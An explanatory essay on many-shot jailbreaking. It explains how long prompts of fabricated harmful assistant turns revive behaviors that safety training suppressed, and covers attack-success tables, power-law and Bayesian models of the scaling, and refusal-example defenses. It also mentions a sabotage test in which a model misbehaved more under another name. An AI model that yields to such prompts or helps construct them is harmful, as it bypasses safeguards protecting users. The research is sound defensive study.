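# How in-context examples bring back behaviors that safety training suppressed

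## What safety training suppresses and what in-context examples do

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by predicting what comes next. Companies that build chat assistants train these models further to refuse harmful requests and disown traits such as callousness. Many-shot jailbreaking counteracts part of that training within a single prompt, which contains dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, followed by a new question. After a handful of exchanges, the model normally still refuses or gives a mild answer, but after a few hundred it tends to continue the pattern. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the attack failed on Anthropic's assistant Claude 2.0 with five examples but succeeded consistently with 256. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same in both cases.

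The number of in-context examples needed to bring back a behavior can serve as a measurement. A behavior that returns after ten examples must in some sense be less deeply suppressed than one that takes two hundred. It is harder to say in what sense, because several different changes to a model could produce the same count.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of books, web pages and code. The result is called a base model. To predict how a quarrel or a forum thread will continue, the model needs some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of each character, and calls these characters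 personas. The training text includes cruel and dishonest people as well as helpful ones, so a base model can imitate both.

A base model can pass for an assistant given the right prompt. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued in the same way. Researchers were using examples this way before anyone measured how many it takes to override an assistant's training.

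Post-training changes the model's weights so that it behaves as an assistant by default, usually by combining three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers to sample requests. In preference optimization, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict human rankings, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. It can also come from a program that checks the answer, such as a test for computer code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment.

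The openly documented OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled during preference optimization and stayed high through reinforcement learning. A claim that "post-training" suppresses a behavior is therefore incomplete without the stage and the training data responsible.

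Early post-training used far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early InstructGPT models together took about 65 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining their base model, GPT-3, which is less than two percent. Developers have since lengthened post-training considerably, so the ratio does not apply to current models. Still, it makes it plausible that early post-training mostly rearranged what the model had learned in pretraining.

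The assistant persona is the helpful, harmless character that results. Some developers write it down in advance. For example, *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, recorded its activations (the network's internal numerical state while it produces text), and computed the directions along which the roles differed most. The default assistant was near one end of the leading direction, close to reviewers and consultants, while bards and ghosts were at the other end. Only one of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, had a public base version, and the directions in that version were nearly the same as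 in the post-trained one. The character therefore seems to be built from what the model learned in pretraining, although one model is weak evidence for a general rule. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models toward a region of the space these directions define but "only loosely tethers" them to it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning happens when a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt starts with thirty questions about cooking and geography, each answered in rhyming couplets, and ends with a question about the boiling point of water. A capable model will most likely answer in rhyme, even though no instruction mentioned rhyme. It won't rhyme in a new conversation without the examples.

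Each question with its answer is one shot, and n stands for the number of shots. The early experiments with GPT-3 typically used 10 to 100. Türkoğlu reports that in one of them, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with examples. The GPT-3 researchers left open whether examples teach a model a new task or help it recognize one it encountered in pretraining. It is similarly unclear whether the examples in a jailbreak teach a model to misbehave or bring out behavior it already had.

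The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how many shots a prompt can hold. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the typical window at the start of 2023 was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels. Prompts with hundreds of full-length exchanges became practical only after context windows grew.

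Chat models also receive prompts with role tags, which mark each piece of text as coming from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user or the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that post-training attaches different expectations to each role. System text is authoritative, user text may contain rudeness, errors or harmful requests, and assistant text is usually well behaved because training optimizes it. A many-shot prompt violates the last expectation by presenting a long record of the assistant behaving badly.

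### Three ways to make a behavior rare

A suppressed behavior is one that post-training has made rare when the prompt contains no examples of it. It need not be dangerous. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested personas with psychopathic or narcissistic traits, as well as one that believes life has no meaning. They describe this last persona as suppressed by post-training but not necessarily harmful.

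A behavior can become rare in more than one way. Suppose a developer trains a model never to rhyme. A user who asks it a single question gets prose, and cannot tell which of the following has happened.

The developer may only have lowered the model's starting probability of rhyming. If so, the model still rhymes as well as before and responds to examples as readily, but it needs more couplets before it starts to rhyme. Plotted against the number of shots, its probability of rhyming follows much the same curve as the untreated model's, shifted toward more shots.

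Training may instead have reduced the learning speed, so that each couplet shifts the odds of a rhyme by less than it used to. If the shift per example is close to zero, no prompt that fits in the context window will bring the rhymes back, even if their starting probability was not especially low.

The last possibility is that the ability is gone. The model can no longer identify which words sound alike, so even a thousand example couplets produce only clumsy near-rhymes. The curve then levels off at a low value, however long the prompt is.

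These outcomes have very different consequences for safety. A lower starting probability only increases the number of examples a jailbreak needs, and context windows keep growing. Slower learning or a low ceiling could protect a model at any length, though slower learning would also be a drawback if it spread to harmless tasks, where users want models to follow examples. Training can also produce a mix of these effects. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether post-training only reweights what a model is inclined to do or alters what it knows. The answer seems to depend on the training. Anil and colleagues found that standard methods left learning speed intact, while Ackerman and Panickssery slowed it with fine-tuning aimed at many-shot prompts.

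When in-context examples bring back a behavior, the ability may have survived post-training, or the examples may have taught it again. If the behavior is a yes-or-no answer to a personality question, the examples could be enough to teach the rule. But if it requires knowledge that none of the examples contains, the prompt cannot have supplied that knowledge, and the case that the ability survived is much stronger.

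### Priors, evidence and personas

Much of the research on this subject uses terms from Bayesian statistics, which an urn problem can introduce. One urn holds nine white balls and one black, and another holds nine black and one white. Someone picks an urn out of sight, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking the mostly black one, then draws balls from it one at a time, putting each back. That 1-in-1,000 chance is the prior, the probability that the urn is the mostly black one before any evidence. The likelihood is how probable a given draw is from each urn. The mostly black urn is nine times as likely to produce a black ball, so each black ball drawn makes the odds that this urn was picked nine times as high. The posterior is the probability that it was picked, given all the draws so far.

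If every ball drawn is black, the posterior probability of the mostly black urn is 0.9% after one ball, 7.5% after two, 42% after three, 87% after four and 98% after five. Most of the increase comes with the third and fourth balls. If the prior were a thousand times smaller, one in a million, the mostly black urn would become the more likely one after seven balls instead of four.

In the analogy, the mostly white urn is the assistant persona, the mostly black one is a persona that misbehaves, and each example in the prompt is a black ball. Lowering a behavior's starting probability corresponds to a smaller prior on the mostly black urn. Slower learning corresponds to each ball carrying less information, as it would if the two urns had more similar contents. Loss of ability has no neat counterpart in the odds, because a model that can no longer produce a behavior won't produce it even when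 the examples clearly point to the misbehaving persona.

A model's prior over personas is a description of its outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an experimenter can measure the probability of the callous answer with no examples, with one, and with fifty. If those probabilities change the way the odds on the urn do, a prior and a rate of updating summarize them and may predict the results for untried prompts. This can work even if the model doesn't store a list of characters or calculate with Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues use the word "belief" for the weight that their equations give to a persona. They fit this weight to the measured probabilities of the model's answers. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead describes the same process as a kind of temporary training while the model processes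 the prompt.

Marks and colleagues apply the Bayesian description to training as well as to prompts. In their account, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and post-training updates it. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the weight of those who would not. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it again. *The persona selection model* explains that many-shot jailbreaks work because their examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with every request.

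Some experimental evidence suggests that a safety-trained model retains characters other than the one it was trained to play. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that where safety training leaves gaps, a model behaves the way pretraining text led it to expect an AI to behave. In a fictional sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved markedly more often when the prompt gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. Further training of a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of misbehavior, even though none of the stories were written to match the tests. Both results are consistent with a prior over characters, but neither experiment measured that prior.

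One commenter on Anthropic's *The persona selection model* objected that most of the evidence for the account could have come out the other way and still have counted in its favor. For example, models trained to write insecure code become malicious in general, but if they had stayed benign, the commenter argued, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. A co-author replied that the code looked deliberately harmful, and that the account would have had trouble explaining the opposite of some other results, such as a model that began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century after learning archaic bird names. The commenter mostly conceded the point about the birds but still asked for predictions made in advance. Counting examples is one way to make them, since a prior and a learning speed estimated from short prompts yield a numerical prediction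 for longer ones. *The persona selection model* leaves open how complete the account is and whether it will still hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training.

### The few-shot attacks of 2023

Before long context windows arrived, researchers had shown that examples could override safety training. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one to twenty examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. They measured how often three open models of about 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied. They classified responses using a search for refusal phrases and a judging model, with a human deciding where the two disagreed. The rates on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, are below; a dash means the examples did not fit or the researchers gave no result.

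| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

GPT-4 shows the pattern most clearly. Five examples had almost no effect, but with ten it complied in nearly half of cases, so a researcher who stopped at five would have concluded that it was immune. The open models had context windows of 4,096 tokens, which could not fit enough examples to complete their curves. The counts are also specific to this setup, because Wei and colleagues took their example requests from AdvBench itself, so the examples resembled the test questions. Their rates are not directly comparable with those of later studies that used other requests and other judges.

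They offered a theory too, an early relative of the Bayesian accounts. It treats a model's output as a mixture of a harmful source, with weight λ, and a safe source, with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ small but, they argue, cannot realistically make it zero. If each example favors the harmful source by a factor of at least e^Δ, then the number of examples that suffices to bring the model within ε of the harmful source's level of risk is

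k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

The important term in the bound is ln(1/λ), so training that makes the harmful source a hundred times less likely adds only about 4.6/Δ examples, as in the one-in-a-million urn example. The proof assumes that earlier conversation changes only the balance between the two sources, not the sources themselves. This amounts to assuming that post-training changes only the starting probability, so the proof cannot show that it does.

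Examples of refusals have the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues put one or two model refusals at the start of the prompt as a defense. Against a single harmful example, one refusal cut Vicuna's compliance from 8% to 2%. Against ten, it cut the rate from 87% to 59%. The theory predicts that an already safe model should need few good examples, since the safe source starts with nearly all the weight, but the defense weakened as the number of harmful examples grew.

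In 2024, Anil and colleagues continued this line of work with prompts more than ten times as long. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* still found the effect in later models in 2026, both in those with downloadable weights and in those that companies offer only through an online interface. It adapted the 2023 defense by placing a single fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt, which substantially lowered the attack's success rate.

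## How the number of examples is measured, and the power law found in 2024

In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Anil and colleagues measured how often the model misbehaved at each prompt length and how much probability it gave to one particular harmful answer. The probabilities changed so regularly with the number of examples that a short formula describes them.

### Building the prompts

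A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, wrote hundreds of answers to questions that a chat assistant would normally refuse. Anil and colleagues shuffled these examples, added the final question, and sent everything to the tested model as a single message. The prompt presented the answers as the tested model's own, although another model had written them. The method required a developer interface because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude sites did not let users insert invented earlier turns.

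One set of test questions consisted of malicious requests. The helpful-only model generated about 2,500 in each of four categories, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers reviewed 200 per category by hand. Another set, from earlier work on evaluating models, contained yes-or-no questions about malign traits, mainly psychopathy but also narcissism, Machiavellianism and a few others. For the last set, the researchers took 568 ordinary questions that people had asked an assistant, on subjects such as cooking and opera, and had the helpful-only model answer them with insults. These questions are innocent, so only the answers go against the model's training.

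The sets also differ in answer length, from a single word for a trait question to up to several paragraphs for a malicious request. A model that answered the trait questions at random would give the psychopathic answer about 50% of the time, so a rate of 50% is roughly chance level for those questions but not for malicious requests.

When measuring how often the model misbehaved, Anil and colleagues used the same final questions at every prompt length and lengthened each prompt by adding exchanges before the existing ones. A difference between the results for 16 and 32 examples therefore comes from the added examples, not from a change of question. In most experiments, the final question came from the same pool as the examples, so the results describe prompts whose examples closely match the final question.

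### Two ways to measure the effect

The more obvious measure is the rate of harmful responses. The model writes an answer to each test question, and a judge decides whether the model refused or complied. For the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself as the judge and gave it about a dozen labeled examples. It agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test cases. For the insults, they asked Claude 2.0 whether any part of the answer was rude, mean or irreverent.

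The other measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Here the model doesn't write anything. The researchers take a harmful answer that already exists, place it after the final question, and read off the probability that the model gives to that exact text:

NLL = average of −log P(harmful answer | n examples, final question)

The average covers many questions and many choices of examples. With natural logarithms, an NLL of 0 means the model is certain to give that answer, 0.7 means a probability of about one half, and 5 means about 1 in 150. The model assigns a probability to every answer in a prompt as it reads, so a single pass over 100 exchanges gives scores for answers with 0 to 99 examples before them.

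NLL can reveal changes that the measured rate of harmful answers misses. Suppose the probability of a one-word harmful answer is 1 in a million with no examples, 1 in 10,000 with four, and 1 in 100 with sixteen. A researcher who collects 256 responses at each length should expect no harmful answers with zero or four examples, and only two or three with sixteen. The NLL, however, falls steadily from 13.8 to 9.2 to 4.6, so the researcher could anticipate that a longer prompt would make the harmful answer more likely.

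The decoding method can widen the gap between the two measures. Ackerman and Panickssery used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. If a response depends on one token with two options, the probability of the harmful option can rise from 1% to 49% without changing any responses, but at 51% every response switches to the harmful option.

NLL has its own weaknesses. It measures only one wording of a harmful answer, though a model can comply in many others. It can also change when a model's style changes but its behavior does not. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues saw the NLL of harmless answers rise during reinforcement learning, which they attributed to a growing difference in style between the model's writing and the answers in their test set. Finally, NLL requires access to token probabilities. Google DeepMind's models did not offer them, so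 the study excluded those models.

### Results on the models of 2023

The tested models are now several generations old, so the numbers here may not apply to current ones. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses to malicious requests that were harmful.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
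| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The table supports Anil and colleagues' report that the attack failed with 5 examples, since even 8 had almost no effect on malicious requests. Their "consistent" success with 256 must mean only that the attack worked in every category, because with 205 examples the model still gave no harmful answer to more than a quarter of the requests about deception and to most of those about violence or hatred. Insults returned with far fewer examples. More than half of Claude 2.0's answers were rude after about 8 examples, and more than 90% were after 256.

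The longest prompts for malicious requests were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau up to that length. Three of the four columns support this. In the fourth, the rate for discrimination rose by only three points between 128 and 205 examples, after nearly doubling in the previous step, which could be the start of a plateau or sampling noise.

Anil and colleagues tested the psychopathy questions on Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make all of them adopt the psychopathic answers, and the rate of such answers ended close to 100%. The companies had trained these models separately, so the effect does not depend on one developer's methods. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, a 2026 study of newer models that accept images as well as text, found that harmful responses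 still become more common as the number of examples grows.

A separate part of the same team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. They used 200 requests, took their examples from answers that HarmBench's creators had already published, and had GPT-4 judge the results. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best earlier method in HarmBench's published results for that model, which used a second model to devise the prompts automatically, had reached 2%. The new result is at the low end of the 29% to 65% range in the table for 128 examples. The team suspected that 31% was an underestimate, because the kinds of request with the lowest rates also had the fewest examples in the prompts. This replication shows that the effect does not depend on one set of code or one judge, but it came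 from the same company and tested the same model.

Ackerman and Panickssery checked the finding in a separate project, although Panickssery had also worked on the original. They measured NLL on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later open model, with up to 48 examples, and found the same kind of decline.

### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted NLL against the number of examples with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that each doubling takes up the same distance, the points came to lie along straight lines once the prompt held enough examples. A straight line on such a plot is a power law. With a for their α and F for their K, the formula is

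NLL = C n^(−a) + F

C sets the height of the curve. When F is zero, C is the NLL after one example, and log C is the intercept, the height of the line at n = 1. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely the behavior is with no examples. This is a reasonable shorthand, but the formula can't be used at n = 0, where it gives an infinite NLL. Anything that makes the harmful answer less likely from the start raises C.

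The exponent a sets how steeply the NLL falls as examples are added. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor by 2^(−a). With a = 0.2, a doubling removes about 13% of that part, and with a = 0.4 about 24%. Going from 10 to 20 examples removes the same fraction as going from 100 to 200, so each added example has less effect than the one before. Anil and colleagues interpret the exponent as the speed of in-context learning, with an exponent of zero meaning that further examples make no difference.

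F is the floor that the NLL approaches with very many examples. If F is positive, the line on the plot flattens toward the right. For a one-word answer, the floor limits how often the behavior can occur, because the answer's probability can't exceed e^(−F). With F = 2, the model would give the harmful answer at most 14% of the time, however long the prompt. For answers of several sentences, the floor can be positive without limiting the behavior. A model that was certain to insult the user would still spread its probability over thousands of possible insults, so the NLL of any one of them would stay well above zero.

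For short prompts, Anil and colleagues found that a modified formula fits better, at least on some tests:

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + F

The curve is nearly flat while n is much smaller than the additional number n_c, and it follows the ordinary power law once n is much larger. This version also gives a finite value at n = 0. It fit the psychopathy results well even at small n, in a family of models older than Claude 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that it may fit better simply because it has one more adjustable number.

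### A worked example

The formula can be turned around to find the number of examples at which the NLL drops to some threshold T:

n = (C / (T − F))^(1/a)

Take a floor of zero and a threshold of 5. The table shows what happens when C doubles, for two values of the exponent.

| C | a | Examples needed to reach an NLL of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.4 | about 6 |
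| 20 | 0.4 | 32 |

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/a), which is 32 when a = 0.2 and about 5.7 when a = 0.4. With the shallow exponent, the number rises from 32 to 1,024, while with the steeper one it rises only from about 6 to 32. The same safety training can therefore look very effective in a model that learns slowly from examples and rather weak in one that learns fast.

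The first and last rows both give 32, but for quite different models. The model in the first row starts with a lower NLL, so the harmful answer is more likely from the beginning, and it learns slowly. The model in the last row starts with twice the NLL and learns twice as fast. A researcher who recorded only the number 32 could not tell them apart, even though after 1,024 examples the slow learner would have an NLL of 2.5 and the fast one 1.25.

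For this reason, Anil and colleagues consider the exponent more important for safety than the intercept. Their own training experiments mostly raised C, which only means that a jailbreak needs a longer prompt. If the 70,000-token prompts were the ones with 205 examples, each exchange took about 340 tokens. At that length, 1,024 exchanges would take about 350,000 tokens, too many for Claude 2.0 but not for the longest context windows of the time.

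A floor above zero also considerably raises the count. If F were 2 instead of zero, the model in the first row would need about 410 examples to reach the threshold, and with F at 5 or more it would never reach it.

### What "the number needed" depends on

The number of examples needed to bring a behavior back depends heavily on the NLL threshold chosen. For the model with C = 10 and a = 0.2, a threshold of 6 gives 13 examples, 5 gives 32 and 4 gives 98. Even an NLL of 5 is far from regular misbehavior, since if the unwanted answer is one word, the model gives it less than 1% of the time. Raising that to 50%, an NLL of about 0.7, would take around 625,000 examples. The faster learner with the same C would need about 790.

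A different threshold can also change which behavior appears more deeply suppressed. In the results for Claude 2.0, deception passes 10% between 16 and 32 examples and discrimination only after 32, so deception seems easier to bring back. At a 50% threshold the order reverses, because discrimination overtakes deception between 64 and 128 examples.

The choice between rate and NLL also matters, because an average NLL does not convert into a rate. Suppose a test has two questions with one-word answers. In one model, both harmful answers have an NLL of 5, so it gives them 0.7% of the time. In another, the harmful answers have NLLs of 0.1 and 9.9. The average is still 5, but this model gives the first harmful answer 90% of the time and the second almost never, for an overall rate of 45%. An average NLL depends heavily on the questions where the model is least likely to give the harmful answer,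 whereas a rate mostly reflects those where it is already likely to.

Ackerman and Panickssery found a case where the two measures gave conflicting results. They tested prompts that replaced the model's usual role tags with makeshift labels. On one set of harmful questions, the NLL kept falling as they added examples, which on its own suggests a jailbreak in progress. But even at 48 examples, the judges found 99% of the model's answers appropriate. The NLL was falling toward the level at which behavior changes but had not reached it.

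The NLL also depends on the length of the scored answer, because Anil and colleagues sum it over every token. Their values are therefore in the hundreds for malicious requests and somewhat above 100 for insults, while the plots for one-word trait questions run from about 10 down to 0.001. A total of 500 means that the model is very unlikely to produce those few hundred words in exactly that order, but it doesn't mean that compliance is practically impossible.

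Ackerman and Panickssery instead use the average per token, which makes long and short answers easier to compare. If every answer had 100 tokens, this would divide C by 100 without changing the exponent, and the threshold would have to shrink by the same factor. An NLL of 5 summed over 100 tokens would mean that the model typically gave each token a probability of 95% and could predict the answer almost word for word, while an NLL of 5 per token would mean a typical probability of only about 0.7%.

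Arora and colleagues score only the part of the response that matters for the behavior, because in a long answer, whether the model complies may depend on the first few words, and the rest is mostly phrasing. Suppose the opening words of an answer have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 10 and the remaining text has an NLL of 190. If examples lower the opening's NLL to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, the model has gone from almost certain refusal to frequent compliance, but the total NLL has dropped only from 200 to 191. A power law without a floor, fitted to those totals, would have a tiny exponent, as if the model had hardly learned from the examples. Exponents from one-word answers therefore can't be compared directly with exponents from long ones.

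With these choices fixed, the curve can be used to forecast. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful answers began to appear on one dataset at an NLL of about 1.0 per token. They used the slope of the curve for the model they had fine-tuned against many-shot prompts to project that its NLL would reach 1.0 at roughly 256 examples. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what they treated as the model's limit. The projection assumes that the original and fine-tuned models have the same threshold, and that a line fitted to results from prompts with at most 48 examples continues straight to 256.

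### Harmless tasks and the question of a shared mechanism

To test whether the power law was specific to jailbreaks, Anil and colleagues gave a model examples from six standard tests unrelated to harm, including trivia questions, logic problems and common-sense reasoning. The NLL of the correct answers also fell along power laws. They took this as some evidence that jailbreaks work through the same mechanisms as ordinary learning from examples. Anthropic's public summary went further, saying that many-shot jailbreaking can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. If the same mechanisms underlie both, it may be hard to block the jailbreak without making the model worse at following legitimate examples.

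According to the paper's appendix, the harmless tests ran on the base model from which Claude 2.0 was made, although Anthropic's summary attributes both sets of curves to Claude 2.0. The jailbreak curves came from models after safety training. The resemblance is therefore between different models, and the comparison does not show how safety training affected Claude 2.0's learning on harmless tasks.

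Anil and colleagues also tried to explain why a language model would produce a power law. They worked out two simplified cases based on attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. In the first, the network condenses each example into a list of numbers, and one attention unit takes the plain average of these lists. Later layers receive information about the examples only through that average. With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average settles toward a fixed value, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To first order, the effects of errors in opposite directions on the model's output cancel, and the remaining effect depends on the square of the error. The gap between the expected probability of the behavior and its limit therefore shrinks in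 proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

In the second case, the marker that opens every prompt always receives some attention. If it gets w times as much as a single example, its share of the total is w/(n + w). Once there are many examples, this share also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the examples' influence grows accordingly.

Both cases predict an exponent of 1 for every model, but the exponents that Anil and colleagues measured varied, for instance with model size. They left testing these mechanisms to future work. Arora and colleagues found that curves that level off with both very few and very many examples fit real models better than a plain power law does. The averaging argument predicts leveling only with very many examples, so they conclude that it "must not capture the real mechanism". This seems too strong, because most of the differences in fit among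 their real models were not statistically significant, and the averaging argument is an approximation for large n that makes no prediction about short prompts. The second case even produces the early flat stretch if the opening marker gets much more attention than any one example, since w/(n + w) hardly changes while n is small compared with w.

A more general difficulty is that power laws can arise without any particular mechanism inside the network. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the structure of the training data can be enough to produce one, whatever the model's design. They trained small networks on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases, and the network had to infer which coin it was from the flips. For a large number of coins, the theory predicts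 that the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as 1/(2n), where n is the number of flips seen, so doubling the flips halves this error. The trained networks followed this prediction closely. Nested structure in language, such as brackets within brackets, can also produce power laws, so ordinary text has at least two separate sources of them.

Jailbreaks and trivia questions could therefore follow the same curve simply because both involve predicting text after training on varied data. The analysis by Riechers and colleagues covers only sequences like those in training, and hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves are probably unlike most of a model's training data. Still, the analysis weakens the inference that tasks with the same curve use the same circuit.

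Their experiment also suggests when a power law should not appear. With only three coins in the bag, the network could eventually rule out the wrong ones, and the avoidable error fell exponentially, much faster than any power law. The shape of the curve depends on how many alternatives there are to distinguish and how similar they are. A model that only had to decide between a well-behaved assistant and a badly behaved one would face a choice like that between two coins, so its avoidable error should also fall exponentially.

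## Why a prior over behaviors predicts a threshold number of examples

If a model has only two personas to choose between, like the two urns, the shot curve depends on only two numbers: how improbable the misbehaving persona is before any example, and how strongly each example favors it. These numbers also determine how many examples it takes to bring the suppressed behavior back.

### From odds to an S-shaped curve

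Write M for the misbehaving persona and A for the assistant persona. Bayes' rule for the odds between them is

P(M | examples) / P(A | examples) = [P(M) / P(A)] × [P(examples | M) / P(examples | A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first factor on the right is the prior odds. If each example depends only on the persona and not on the other examples, the last factor is a product of likelihood ratios, one per example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

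log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum over examples of ln [P(example | M) / P(example | A)]

Each term in the sum is the evidence from one example. Suppose every example is twice as likely to come from M as from A. Each one then adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the log odds, and after n examples the probability of M is

P(M | n examples) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log prior odds + 0.69n)))

| Examples | Probability of M, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Probability of M, prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
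|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |

Both columns follow the same S-shaped curve, about ten examples apart. The probability stays close to zero at first, climbs from 10% to 90% within about six examples, and then levels off. The tenth example adds the same amount of evidence as the first, but it changes the probability much more, only because the log odds are by then close to zero, where a small shift has the largest effect on the probability.

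The two personas are equally likely when the log odds reach zero. This happens at the crossover number

N* = ln(1 / prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio)

which is about 10 for prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and about 20 for 1 to 1,000,000. Making the prior odds a thousand times smaller adds ten examples, however small they were before. To make a jailbreak need 100 examples, training would have to push the prior odds down to about 1 in 10^30.

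If a persona's prior is exactly zero, no number of examples can bring back its behavior, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Without examples in the prompt, a persona with zero weight and one with a weight of one in a billion would look the same in any practical test, but thirty examples would bring back only the second.

The number of examples matters only because of the evidence they contain. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) checks this with modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). The researchers controlled what share of the examples distinguished one task from another, so they knew exactly how much evidence each prompt contained. The evidence grew in proportion to the number of examples, at a rate set by that share. When no example distinguished the tasks, the evidence stayed at zero however long the prompt was.

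### The origin of the idea

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues gave the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They asked why a model trained to continue ordinary documents can learn from a list of examples, which looks unlike those documents.

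Their answer starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict it well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading, which Xie and colleagues call the latent concept. A prompt that gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian points to the same concept, so the model completes a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". In their notation, the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its posterior probability:

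p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to e^(nr), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value for every wrong concept, their weights shrink exponentially and only the right concept remains.

A list of examples is improbable under every concept. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump can add error to the inference. Xie and colleagues therefore require that the evidence within each example outweigh the error from the jumps between examples, a condition they call distinguishability. They also assume that the right concept appeared in pretraining and has a nonzero prior. Under these and some technical assumptions, they prove that the model's predictions approach the best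 possible accuracy as the number of examples goes to infinity. The proof doesn't give the number of examples needed, but it shows that imitating documents can be enough to produce Bayesian learning from a prompt.

In a test of the theory, small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts were more accurate when given more examples or longer ones. More examples made no difference when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training, which is what a prior of zero would produce.

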